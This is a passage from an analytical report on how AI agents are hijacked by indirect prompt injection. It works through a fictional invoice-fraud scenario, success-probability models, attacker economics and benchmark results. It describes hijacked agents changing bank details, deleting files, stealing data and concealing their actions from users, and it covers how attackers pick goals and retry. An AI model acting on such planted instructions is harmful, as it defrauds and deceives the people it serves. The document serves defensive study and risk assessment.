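# Forecasting When Hijacked AI Agents Become Reliably Dangerous

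## What agent hijacking is and why an attack can fail to do harm

Agent hijacking means getting an AI agent to pursue an attacker's goal instead of, or alongside, its user's goal. Attackers usually do this through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a code file. Security researchers have known about the problem since early 2023 but have no complete cure. For a while, much of the protection against it was accidental. In tests in early 2025, hijacked agents often tried to do what the attacker wanted but botched it. Agents have become far more competent since then, so anyone who deploys them has reason to ask how fast that protection is disappearing and what has replaced it.

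### A model, its tools and one stream of text

An agent is built around a model, today nearly always a large language model, which is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A model alone cannot send an email. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools for taking actions. The tools might be a web browser, a mailbox, a command line or a company's payment system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber security agencies, also lists the agent's permissions, meaning what it may read, change and send. It stresses that these permissions directly determine how much risk an agent can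 introduce.

The parts work in a loop. The software sends the model a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools. The model replies, and if the reply names a tool and what to do with it, the software carries out the action. It then adds the result (such as the web page or the body of the email) to the text and sends all of it back to the model, which picks the next action. A long job can take dozens of rounds with nobody watching.

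The weakness lies in that growing text, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email together. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains that developers use role labels to divide the text into the user's words, the model's own reasoning and outside material, which is supposed to carry the least authority. But the labels are part of the same text, and the model has to learn to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that this is because the model has no internal separation between "instructions" and "data". It only predicts the next token, the word or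 piece of a word most likely to follow.

Engineers have solved this kind of problem before. Telephone networks once carried control commands on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a new standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C sees no equivalent fix for language models and thinks there may never be one. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that an outsider may always be able to trick into misusing its authority.

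### Where the attack came from

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote up some examples by Riley Goodside in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). In the simplest example, the attack made the model answer a translation request with a taunt. The person who typed the attack was also the one using the model, so there was no real victim.

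Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an application which fetches web pages or emails for a user also fetches whatever strangers have written there. They coined the term *indirect* prompt injection for attacks that arrive this way, and demonstrated them on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves. Indirect attacks take less effort and are more dangerous than direct ones, because a single poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain*).

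Greshake and colleagues also noted in 2023 that an attacker might not need to script an attack in detail, because it could be enough to state the goal and let the model work out the steps. This matters more now than it did then. Unlike ordinary malware, which has to include the code for its attack, planted text relies on the agent's abilities, so an attack that fails against this year's agent could work unchanged against next year's.

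NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, treats agent hijacking as one type of indirect prompt injection, while NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* uses the terms as synonyms. Distinguishing them is useful because an injection can occur without a hijacking, as when an agent reads planted instructions but carries on with its work.

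### What does not count as hijacking

Users can themselves misuse agents, for instance by telling one to harass somebody or break into a computer. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), Meta's test of web-browsing agents, sorts the research by who is malicious. If the user is malicious, the agent ought to refuse. In a hijacking, the user is honest and the material the agent reads is hostile, so refusing the user would achieve nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a case in between, in which an employee outside the IT department asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and also delete the firewall logs. The company is the victim, but the attack came as an ordinary request from a user, so it counts as misuse.

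Agents also misbehave when no one is attacking them. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an assistant that a gym member had asked to book classes. As a shortcut to that goal, the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal.

An attacker can also steal an agent's access. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys, and someone who copies a key can act under the agent's name without manipulating a model.

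Some real attacks fall between these categories. Willison (2026) wrote about an attack on coding agents in August and then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website. The exploit came from the environment in which the agent ran. Cases like this make counts of "prompt injection" incidents less precise than they look.

### One attack, stage by stage

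Suppose a small building firm gives an agent access to its mailbox and accounts software. Each morning the bookkeeper asks it to read the suppliers' emails, enter any new invoices and write her a short summary. A fraudster sends the firm what looks like a price list, but it contains instructions meant to make the agent replace the timber supplier's bank account number on file with the fraudster's own.

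For the fraud to work, the agent first has to receive the planted instructions. The email must get past the spam filter, the agent must open it, and the instructions must arrive intact. Next, the agent has to adopt the fraudster's goal as part of its work. Then it has to carry out the goal by finding the timber supplier's record, opening it, changing the right field, and saving the change, all without returning to the invoices before it finishes. Evtimov and colleagues suspect that many attacks fail at this last stage, since most goals useful to an attacker take several correct actions in a row.

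Finally, the attack has to go unnoticed until the attacker benefits. The fraudster gets no money until the firm pays its bills on Friday, and if the agent's summary mentions new bank details for the timber supplier, the bookkeeper may well call the supplier to check. Concealment is therefore part of the attack, and it was scored in a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues. In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent do the harmful thing and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's closing message. In one of them, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary that leaves it out. A full record of the agent's actions usually exists, but few users will read something so long. Even an auditor might miss the change, because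 an authorised agent made it through the normal channel.

Brodt and colleagues divide attacks into seven stages, including gaining a lasting foothold and spreading to other systems, and note that attackers freely skip or merge stages. The building firm example has fewer stages, but enough to show where an attack can fail.

### Four reasons why nothing happened

Friday comes, and the timber supplier gets its money as usual. There are four quite different ways to explain this.

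The agent may have tried to follow the planted instructions and failed. Perhaps it opened the supplier's record but changed the telephone number by mistake, or left the page without saving. Evtimov and colleagues found that their agents began following planted instructions far more often than they finished the attacker's task. They called this "security through incompetence" (a later version of *WASP* has "security by incompetence"). This protection is hard to rely on because the firm wants its agent to be good at finding a record, editing the right field and saving it. An upgrade that improves those skills also removes the protection.

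The fraudster may also have made a mistake, such as naming a supplier the firm does not use, or the mail system may have cut off half of his text. From outside, a badly delivered attack looks the same as an incompetent agent, and researchers can also confuse the two. Some agents in the *WASP* tests worked from screenshots, and Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the full instruction may not always have been visible in them. Some of the apparent incompetence in such results may therefore be due to poor delivery. Attackers can fix their mistakes, and sometimes they need only try again. When NIST staff repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

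A third possibility is that nobody with a motive tried, so the price list contained no injected instructions. In December 2025, Willison (2025) worried that no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm had yet appeared, and that without one nobody would care. He was discussing an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how organisations that get away with ignoring safety rules come to regard doing so as normal. Waiting can be reasonable. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that for most companies, rushing to make their models robust is likely to be counterproductive, and money spent defending against an attack nobody attempts is wasted. But a firm that waits is relying on others having no motive to attack, and motives change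 as agents gain access to more that is worth stealing.

An attack can also fail because a deliberate safeguard stopped it. The accounts software might hold every change of bank details until a second employee has telephoned the supplier, or the firm might have denied write access to any agent that reads outside mail. David C recommends deterministic safeguards like these, which constrain what the system can do whatever the model outputs. They keep the account number unchanged even if the agent is thoroughly hijacked and very skilful.

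Only this kind of protection is worth relying on, because the firm chose it, can inspect it, and keeps it when the model improves or the fraudster writes again. Even so, not every designed protection works. Training a model to resist planted instructions is also a design choice, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time against Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. NIST staff and British colleagues then wrote attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a system, Prudentia, that blocked every attack in the *WASP* tests, even when diverting the agent counted as a success. But those attacks were written before Prudentia existed, and Dziemian and colleagues point to other defences that had stopped every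 attack in reported tests but failed once attackers adapted.

The firm's bank statement looks the same in all four cases, so the bookkeeper would need a record of what the agent read and did to tell them apart. A supplier's file opened and abandoned suggests that the agent bungled the task. A search for a supplier that does not exist suggests a careless fraudster, and a refused change shows that the protection worked. If the mailbox contained no planted text, nobody tried. David C advises keeping such records because they can also give early warning. Attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so an agent's failed actions can be a sign that somebody is practising.

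### Proof of concept and weaponised exploit

Security specialists also distinguish successful attacks by how dependable they are. An exploit is a working way to abuse a flaw. A proof of concept shows that the flaw can be exploited, but it may not work dependably; Goodside's taunting translation was one. Evtimov and colleagues object that making an agent print a silly sentence doesn't show whether an attacker could do real damage. A weaponised exploit is dependable enough for people who did not write it to use in real attacks. Suppose a researcher writes text that gets the building firm's agent to change an account number once in twenty tries on a test machine. That text is a proof of concept, and it becomes a weaponised exploit once a fraudster with no technical skill can buy it, send it to a thousand firms and count on a steady share of the payments. With ordinary software, somebody usually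 has to work on a proof of concept to make it that dependable, but an attack on an agent may become more dependable when a developer releases a new model.

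## A simple model of when a hijacked agent becomes dangerous

Whether a new model turns an unreliable attack into a dependable one depends on where the attack was failing before. The chance that the fraudster gets the building firm's money is the product of four probabilities, one for each stage of his attack:

P(harm) = P(agent reads the injection) × P(hijacked, given that it reads) × P(completes, given hijacked) × P(not stopped, given that it completes)

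This is the usual rule for combining conditional probabilities, so it holds for any attack, provided all four numbers come from the same attacks on the same agent. Multiplying a hijack rate from a test with crude attacks by a completion rate from a test with easy goals would give a number that applies to neither test.

### What a single success rate hides

Developers often publish one attack success rate per model, which can make two agents look equally safe even when they respond to attacks very differently. Suppose both agents always read the planted text and nothing blocks a completed attack. The older agent starts on the attacker's task in 50% of attacks and completes 10% of those, so attacks succeed 5% of the time. The newer agent starts in 5% of attacks but completes 95% of those, so attacks succeed 4.75% of the time.

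If an upgrade brought the older agent to 95% completion, attacks on it would succeed 47.5% of the time. The same upgrade wouldn't change the rate for the newer agent, which already completes nearly everything it starts. The newer agent's safety depends on its resistance to hijacking, and better attacks can overcome that resistance, as NIST's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

An agent can also seem safe because it fails to read the injection. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a platform for staging attacks on agents, reports that indirect attacks succeeded 31% of the time against OSS-120B and about 66% against GPT-5.2. OSS-120B had weaker safety training but did better because it could handle less text at once and so missed some of the planted instructions. That protection would disappear if the model could handle more text.

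Many tests remove this effect by including only cases where the agent sees the attack. Evtimov and colleagues sent their agents straight to the poisoned page. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports test results for the model, counts only the injections that the model encountered while browsing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions from the point of injection, each with an attack goal that the agent could achieve in a single turn. Such a test comes close to measuring the hijack rate alone and would give little idea of whether the agent could finish a longer attack.

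### Why dependability can arrive quickly

Security through incompetence depends on hijacked agents rarely completing attacks. The most easily hijacked agent that Evtimov and colleagues tested finished only about a fifth of the attacks it began. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this protection can disappear.

Suppose the fraudster's goal takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with independent probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the attack. The completion rate is then p^n. For ten steps, it is 11% when p is 0.80, 60% when p is 0.95 and 90% when p is 0.99. A developer who tested only single steps would see a moderate improvement from 80% to 95%, even though the attack had gone from usually failing to usually working.

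Each time the agent's error rate per step halves, the attack's completion rate rises to roughly its square root. If the agent starts with errors in 20% of steps, successive halvings raise the completion rate of a ten-step attack from 11% to 35%, 60%, 78% and 88%. Most of the rise comes in the first two halvings, so an attack nearly always failing today is weak evidence that it will fail after the next upgrade or two.

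As agents improve, attacks with more steps will stay difficult for longer. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete a fifty-step attack only 8% of the time, and at 99% it would still fail about two times in five. But the attacker chooses the goal, and will prefer one that takes fewer steps if it is worth as much.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used a version of this model that replaces steps with time. It builds on work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. If h is the 50% time horizon and T is the length of the task, then

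success = 2^(−T/h)

Here h works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Solving for T gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32h, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145h. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour could therefore do 19-minute tasks with 80% reliability, but only 52-second tasks with 99% reliability.

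The attacker's task stays the same length while h grows. In this model, an attack works 6% of the time when h is a quarter of the attack's length, and 84% of the time four doublings later, when h is four times the attack's length. Reaching 99% takes about four more doublings, so progress slows once an attack is fairly dependable. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, as METR then estimated, agents would reach 99% success on a given task about four years after they reached 50%.

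### How well the half-life model fits

Ord compared his curves with METR's results for six agents on tasks mainly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. His curves fitted some agents better than METR's own curves did and others worse. He judged the overall fit about as good, although his curve has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. He did not run a formal statistical test, and he left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task. METR's tasks were not designed to resemble attacks, so applying the model to a hijacked agent requires assuming that the pattern also holds for attacks.

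The fit is worse for short tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Ord's formula predicts that they would be about three times shorter. The agents failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies. Kwa and colleagues also had too little data to measure horizons confidently at success rates as high as 95%.

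Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change over time. This adds an exponent κ to Ord's formula, which becomes 2^(−(T/h)^κ). A κ below 1 means that the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of κ were roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for humans. The Weibull and METR curves fitted about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted that Hamilton's evidence had overturned his assumption of a constant failure rate.

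With κ at 0.6, an attack four times as long as the agent's horizon would work 20% of the time, compared with 6% under the half-life model. But the 99% horizon of an agent with a one-hour horizon would shrink from 52 seconds to about three. Long attacks would therefore begin to work sooner than the half-life model implies, while near-certain success would take longer to reach. How much longer is unclear, because Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, and Ord concluded that the data are insufficient to determine which is right.

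One objection to both p^n and the half-life is that agents notice and fix mistakes. Ord took his model's good fit as a hint that the agents of early 2025 were poor at this. But Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes markedly better than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat whatever had not worked.

If the agent catches and fixes a share r of its errors, the chance that each step ends well in the p^n model rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. An agent that gets 80% of steps right on the first try and fixes three quarters of its errors has an effective p of 0.95, so it completes a ten-step attack 60% of the time instead of 11%. Better repair can therefore remove the accidental protection that errors provide, even if the agent makes as many as before. Some errors can't be repaired, though, such as emailing the stolen file to the wrong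 address.

Hamilton's falling failure rate may come from averaging over easy and hard tasks rather than from such repair. Even if the failure rate is constant within each task, averaging over tasks with different rates produces a curve that flattens out at long durations, just as it would if each agent failed less often as it worked. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however much data is used.

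Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao analysed METR's runs and found no evidence that failure rates decline within tasks. In the older of two data releases, the runs of five leading models are evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

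Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who found that in 83% of cases an agent either succeeded in every run of a task or failed in every run. If runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. An average completion rate of 50% could therefore mean that the agent nearly always reaches half of the possible goals and almost never reaches the rest. An attacker who can test goals beforehand will pick one that nearly always works, so the agent is already reliable for that attacker.

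### Trying again

The fraudster can also send another email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. This chance rises quickly with k even when q is small, so most modest success rates would offer little protection against a patient attacker.

Anthropic's November 2025 launch chart for Claude Opus 4.5 allows a test of the formula. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) lists the chart's values for five models. The table compares these values, in percent, with those expected if attempts were independent.

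| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10, if independent | 100 attempts | 100, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 | 38 | 63.0 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 | 41.9 | 53 | 72.4 | >99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3 | 51.1 | 58 | 85.6 | >99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 74 | 87.8 | >99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 60.7 | 74 | 92.0 | >99 |

The system card attributes the results at one, ten and a hundred attempts to Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a selection of attacks that had worked against several models. The 63.0% must include attacks typed directly by a malicious user, because Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, reports only 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts when the benchmark is limited to indirect injection and the grading is corrected. The chart is almost certainly not a pure test of hijacking or a coding test, though it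 is sometimes taken for one.

For every model, repeated attempts raised the attack success rate less than the formula implies. The most likely reason is that scenarios vary in difficulty. Suppose 37% of the scenarios are immune to these attacks and each attempt in the others has a 7.5% chance of success. The rates for Opus 4.5 would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as measured. This two-way split is surely too simple, and the same calculation gives rates that are too high for the other models at ten attempts (71% for Gemini 3 Pro, against an actual 60.7%), so their scenarios probably range more gradually from easy to hard. The attacks may also resemble each other, in which case a model that resists one will tend to resist the next.

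The pattern also appears in tests of indirect injection alone. In a browser test with 389 scenarios and ten attack texts for each, 6.4% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one would have succeeded in 48% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 18.8%. In Anthropic's coding test, an adaptive attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time at the first attempt and reached 10% of its goals within 200 attempts, where independence would give about 45%. (These results are with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting; without it, they were 0.7% and 17.5%.) Learning from failure should raise an attacker's success above the rate independence predicts, so the goals must have differed greatly in difficulty. Results were equally uneven in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, where participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 on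 only 13 of 37 harmful behaviours but against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on all 37.

Attacks succeed less often against newer models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. If attempts were independent, the fifteen-attempt rate would be about 3%. Because the 0.2% figure is rounded, the difference is too small to reveal much about the formula.

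Retrying also gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the fraudster keeps trying until he succeeds or the firm spots a failed attempt and blocks him. If the firm spots one failure in twenty, he gets through about half the time. If it spots half of them, he gets through less than 10% of the time, even though the agent is just as easy to hijack.

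### When an attack pays

How high a success rate is dangerous depends on what the attacker spends and stands to gain. If an attack costs C, brings in G when it works and succeeds with probability q, it pays on average when qG exceeds C, that is, when

q > C/G

An agent is *reliably dangerous* for a given kind of attack once the product of the probabilities that it reads the attack, is hijacked, completes the attacker's task and isn't stopped exceeds this break-even value. The same agent can be reliably dangerous to some victims but not others.

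Suppose it costs $20,000 to develop the attack on the building firm's agent, emailing each extra firm costs a cent, and each redirected payment brings in $2,000. Against a single firm, the attack would lose money even if it succeeded. Against a hundred similar firms, the development cost falls to $200 per firm, and the attack breaks even at a success rate of 10%. Against ten thousand, it breaks even at 0.1%. At that rate any single email will almost certainly fail, so "reliable" here describes the fraudster's total income. That income could still end suddenly, because firms that use the same agent may all become immune on the day its developer releases a fix.

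Planted text suits attacks on this scale because one poisoned page can reach many agents. The victims also pay for the work. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a rough calculation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Ord's half-life to estimate that the cost of each success grows exponentially with the length of the task. A company running its own agents on long jobs has to bear that cost, but a fraudster who hijacks other people's agents avoids most of it.

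An attack on a single valuable target has to work much more often. If it costs $200,000 to study one large company's payment system and prepare an attack that would bring in $500,000, the attack needs a 40% chance of success to break even. If a failed attack costs the attacker a further L, the break-even probability becomes (C + L)/(G + L). If discovery would cost the attacker secret access worth $300,000, for example, the required chance rises to 62.5%. Vandals and hostile governments may have motives other than money, so their G may not match the financial gain.

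Now suppose that agents at all these companies read the injection 90% of the time and fall for it 25% of the time when they do, and that 80% of completed attacks go unstopped. If the agents made no mistakes in carrying out the attack, it would succeed 18% of the time. If the attack takes ten steps and the agent gets each right with probability 0.80, the success rate is only 1.9%. The fraudster can already make money from ten thousand firms but not from a hundred. At 0.95 per step, the rate is 10.8%, and the attack on a hundred firms begins to pay. At 0.99 it is 16.3%, still far below the 40% that the attack on the large company needs. Further gains in competence can't raise the rate above 18%, but a more persuasive text or a way past the company's checks could.

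## Experiments that separate being hijacked from finishing the attack

In 2025, two groups of researchers published tests that separately scored whether each attack hijacked the agent and whether the agent then completed it. In the first group's tests, hijacked agents usually failed to complete the attack. The second group later added newer models and found that such failures quickly became rare.

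### Hijacked agents that lost their way

In April 2025, Evtimov and colleagues set up working copies of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and the discussion forum Reddit. The attacker in their tests has only an ordinary user's powers, and so can post an issue or a comment but can't change the page around it. The researchers wrote 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project, making the attacker a project owner, or changing the email address on the user's account, and checked that each was achievable on the copied sites. The agent's user asks for something easy, like adding a thumbs-up. Each attacker goal is paired with two different user requests and two ways of delivering the injection, which makes 84 tasks for each agent configuration.

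Every run received two scores. GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the injection had diverted it from the user's task. A fixed rule then checked whether the attack had succeeded, for example whether the stolen data had reached the attacker's server. The completion rate is the rate of successful attacks divided by the rate of diversion. The table shows the completion rate for four agents, in percent, next to their success rate on ordinary tasks on the same two sites with no attack.

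| Agent | Hijack rate | Attack success rate | Completion rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7 | 16.7 | 19 | 21 |
| GPT-4o with annotated screenshots | 42.9 | 3.6 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5 | 2.4 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 58.3 | 6.0 | 10 | 2 |

These agents were bad at both attacks and ordinary work. The hijacked o1 finished about one attack in five, and an undisturbed o1 finished about the same share of ordinary tasks. The match is looser for Claude, which had to open a browser and log in by itself, and then tended to forget which page to start from. The completion rates also rest on very few successes. GPT-4o's 8%, for example, is 3 attacks out of 36.

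To find out where attacks failed, Evtimov and colleagues took one user request, ran GPT-4o against all 21 attacker goals and labelled each action by hand as helping the attacker, the user or neither. In nearly half the runs, the first action after reading the injection helped the attacker, for instance by opening the project's security settings. In some of these runs, the agent then returned to the user's task. In many others, it clicked on things that helped neither side, even while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal. One successful attack took about five steps, in which the agent opened the account settings, typed in the attacker's email address and saved it.

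Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the agent's ability, rather than the strength of the attack, was the main bottleneck. Their results for each delivery method complicate this conclusion. With one method, they hijacked Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 34 of 42 tasks, and it finished none of the attacks. With the other, they hijacked it in only 11 tasks, but it finished 3 of the attacks. The o1 agent completed 10% of the attacks it began under the first method and 32% under the second, so its overall figure of 19% averages two different rates. If lack of skill were the only obstacle, the delivery method should have mattered less. Some of the protection that seemed to come from the agents' incompetence would have disappeared if the attacker had chosen the better method.

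The hijack rate is also less reliable than the success rate, because it depends on a model's judgement. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, compared two ways of scoring whether an agent had carried out a harmful action. Across 100 runs, fixed rules agreed with human readers 98% of the time and a model judge 80%. When the judge disagreed, it had often rejected an attack that worked in a slightly different way than planned. Errors in a test can also make it count hijackings that never happened. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 62.8% to 0% after a correction to the test software. The earlier version had failed to deliver some of the injections and had scored runs wrongly.

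### Why deleting files worked and stealing them did not

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a whole computer, using a virtual desktop connected to copies of a file-sharing site, a forum and a team chat. The user asks the agent to look up instructions online and follow them, for example to install a program, but an attacker has added other instructions to the page. There are nine user tasks and 24 attacker goals, with four variants of each pairing, for a total of 864 cases. In the main test, the agent starts on the page with the attacker's instructions, so that it doesn't appear safe merely because it failed to find the page.

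Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted an attempt or a success if it occurred in any run, which raises both rates. They also published how many cases succeeded at least twice and how many succeeded all three times. Averaging these two figures with the at-least-once figure gives the rate for a single run. By this calculation, GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 80% of runs and achieved it in 54%, a completion rate of 68%. The computer-use version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempted it in 49% and achieved it in 32%, a completion rate of 66%. For Sonnet 3.5 the completion rate was 35%.

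These rates are several times higher than those on the copied GitLab and Reddit sites, probably mainly because many of the goals were easier. Tampering with the user's computer, say by deleting a system file, can take a single command. GPT-4o attempted such goals in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the website, and achieved them in 90% to 95%. To steal a file, the agent has to extract its contents and then post or upload them where the attacker can read them. On the file-sharing site and the forum, all seven agent configurations had a 0% success rate at theft, although GPT-4o attempted it in 73% and 88% of cases, respectively. Theft succeeded only in the team chat, which is designed for sending things to people, with success rates of 3% to 33%.

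Small errors accumulating over several steps can't fully explain those zeros. In single runs, GPT-4o finished about 90% of the tampering attacks it began. If it also got 90% of the steps in a theft right, it would complete a ten-step theft about a third of the time. Either some step was beyond every agent tested, or the agents ran out of steps. Liao and colleagues allowed only ten steps per run, and they suspect that this limit often kept agents from finishing the user's own task after an injection had diverted them. These attacks could therefore start succeeding abruptly, either when a new model acquires the missing skill or when an agent is given dozens of steps, as agents at work often are.

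### How fifty attacks ended

Liao and colleagues then took 50 tasks and had the agents start each one from the beginning, find the poisoned page themselves and work for up to 50 steps. They read every run and sorted it by how it ended. Besides the older agents, they tested four newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, and Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, which stops to consult the user before critical actions or when it suspects an injection. In the second row of the table, the user approves every request Operator makes.

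| Agent | Never reached the injection | Ignored it | Detected it | Tried but failed to finish | Stopped suddenly | Stopped by a check | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Operator, user approves everything | 11 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 24 of 50 (48%) |
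| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Two of the columns count runs that show incompetence, in which the agent either never found the page or tried to carry out the attack and couldn't. Together they cover 22 of 50 runs with Sonnet 3.7, 17 of 50 with Opus 4, 5 of 50 with Sonnet 4.5, 3 of 46 with Opus 4.5 and none of 50 with Opus 4.6. Of the attacks that an agent clearly took up, the share it finished rose from 78% with Sonnet 3.7 to 80% with Opus 4, 86% with Sonnet 4.5, 97% with Opus 4.5 and 100% with Opus 4.6.

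The attack success rate, by contrast, barely moved at first, climbed to 83% as newer agents stopped getting lost, and fell back to 50% when Opus 4.6 began to recognise injections. Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 therefore have the same attack success rate for nearly opposite reasons. Of the 25 attacks that failed against Sonnet 3.7, 22 failed because it could not reach the injection or could not finish the attack. All 25 that failed against Opus 4.6 did so because it identified the injection as an attack and kept to the user's task. Opus 4.5, which came between the two, was no longer protected by an inability to complete attacks, and it seldom recognised injections.

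Once Sonnet 3.7 reached the injection, it began the attack in 32 of 35 runs. An attacker who found a way to hijack Opus 4.6 that often would succeed about 91% of the time, because nothing after the hijacking would stop the attack. The user might not notice, since in every successful attack on Operator and Sonnet 3.7, the agent also completed the user's task.

The exact percentages call for caution. Liao and colleagues picked these 50 tasks because attacks on them had succeeded most often in the main test, so the 83% figure is a poor guide to how a typical attack would fare. The selection also leaves out the thefts that had scored zero, so the table mostly covers short goals. Opus 4.6 finished all 25 attacks it took up, but a model with a true failure rate of 11% would still do that about one time in twenty.

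Five of the seven rows are for Anthropic models, and the other two are for a single OpenAI agent under different supervision. Another developer's models might have learned to detect injections before they learned to finish attacks, in which case there would have been no peak. The printed outcomes for Sonnet 4.5 also add up to only 47 of 50 runs, and ten of those 47 simply stopped, so the number of botched attacks could be anywhere from 5 to 18. Without that row, botched attacks would still fall from 22 to none.

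Opus 4.6's detections need the most caution because the injections were fixed texts that people wrote by hand before the model existed. *Black-box indirect prompt injection against OS-level computer-use agents* warns that such tests may underestimate what an adaptive attacker can do.

### Capability and completed harm in later tests

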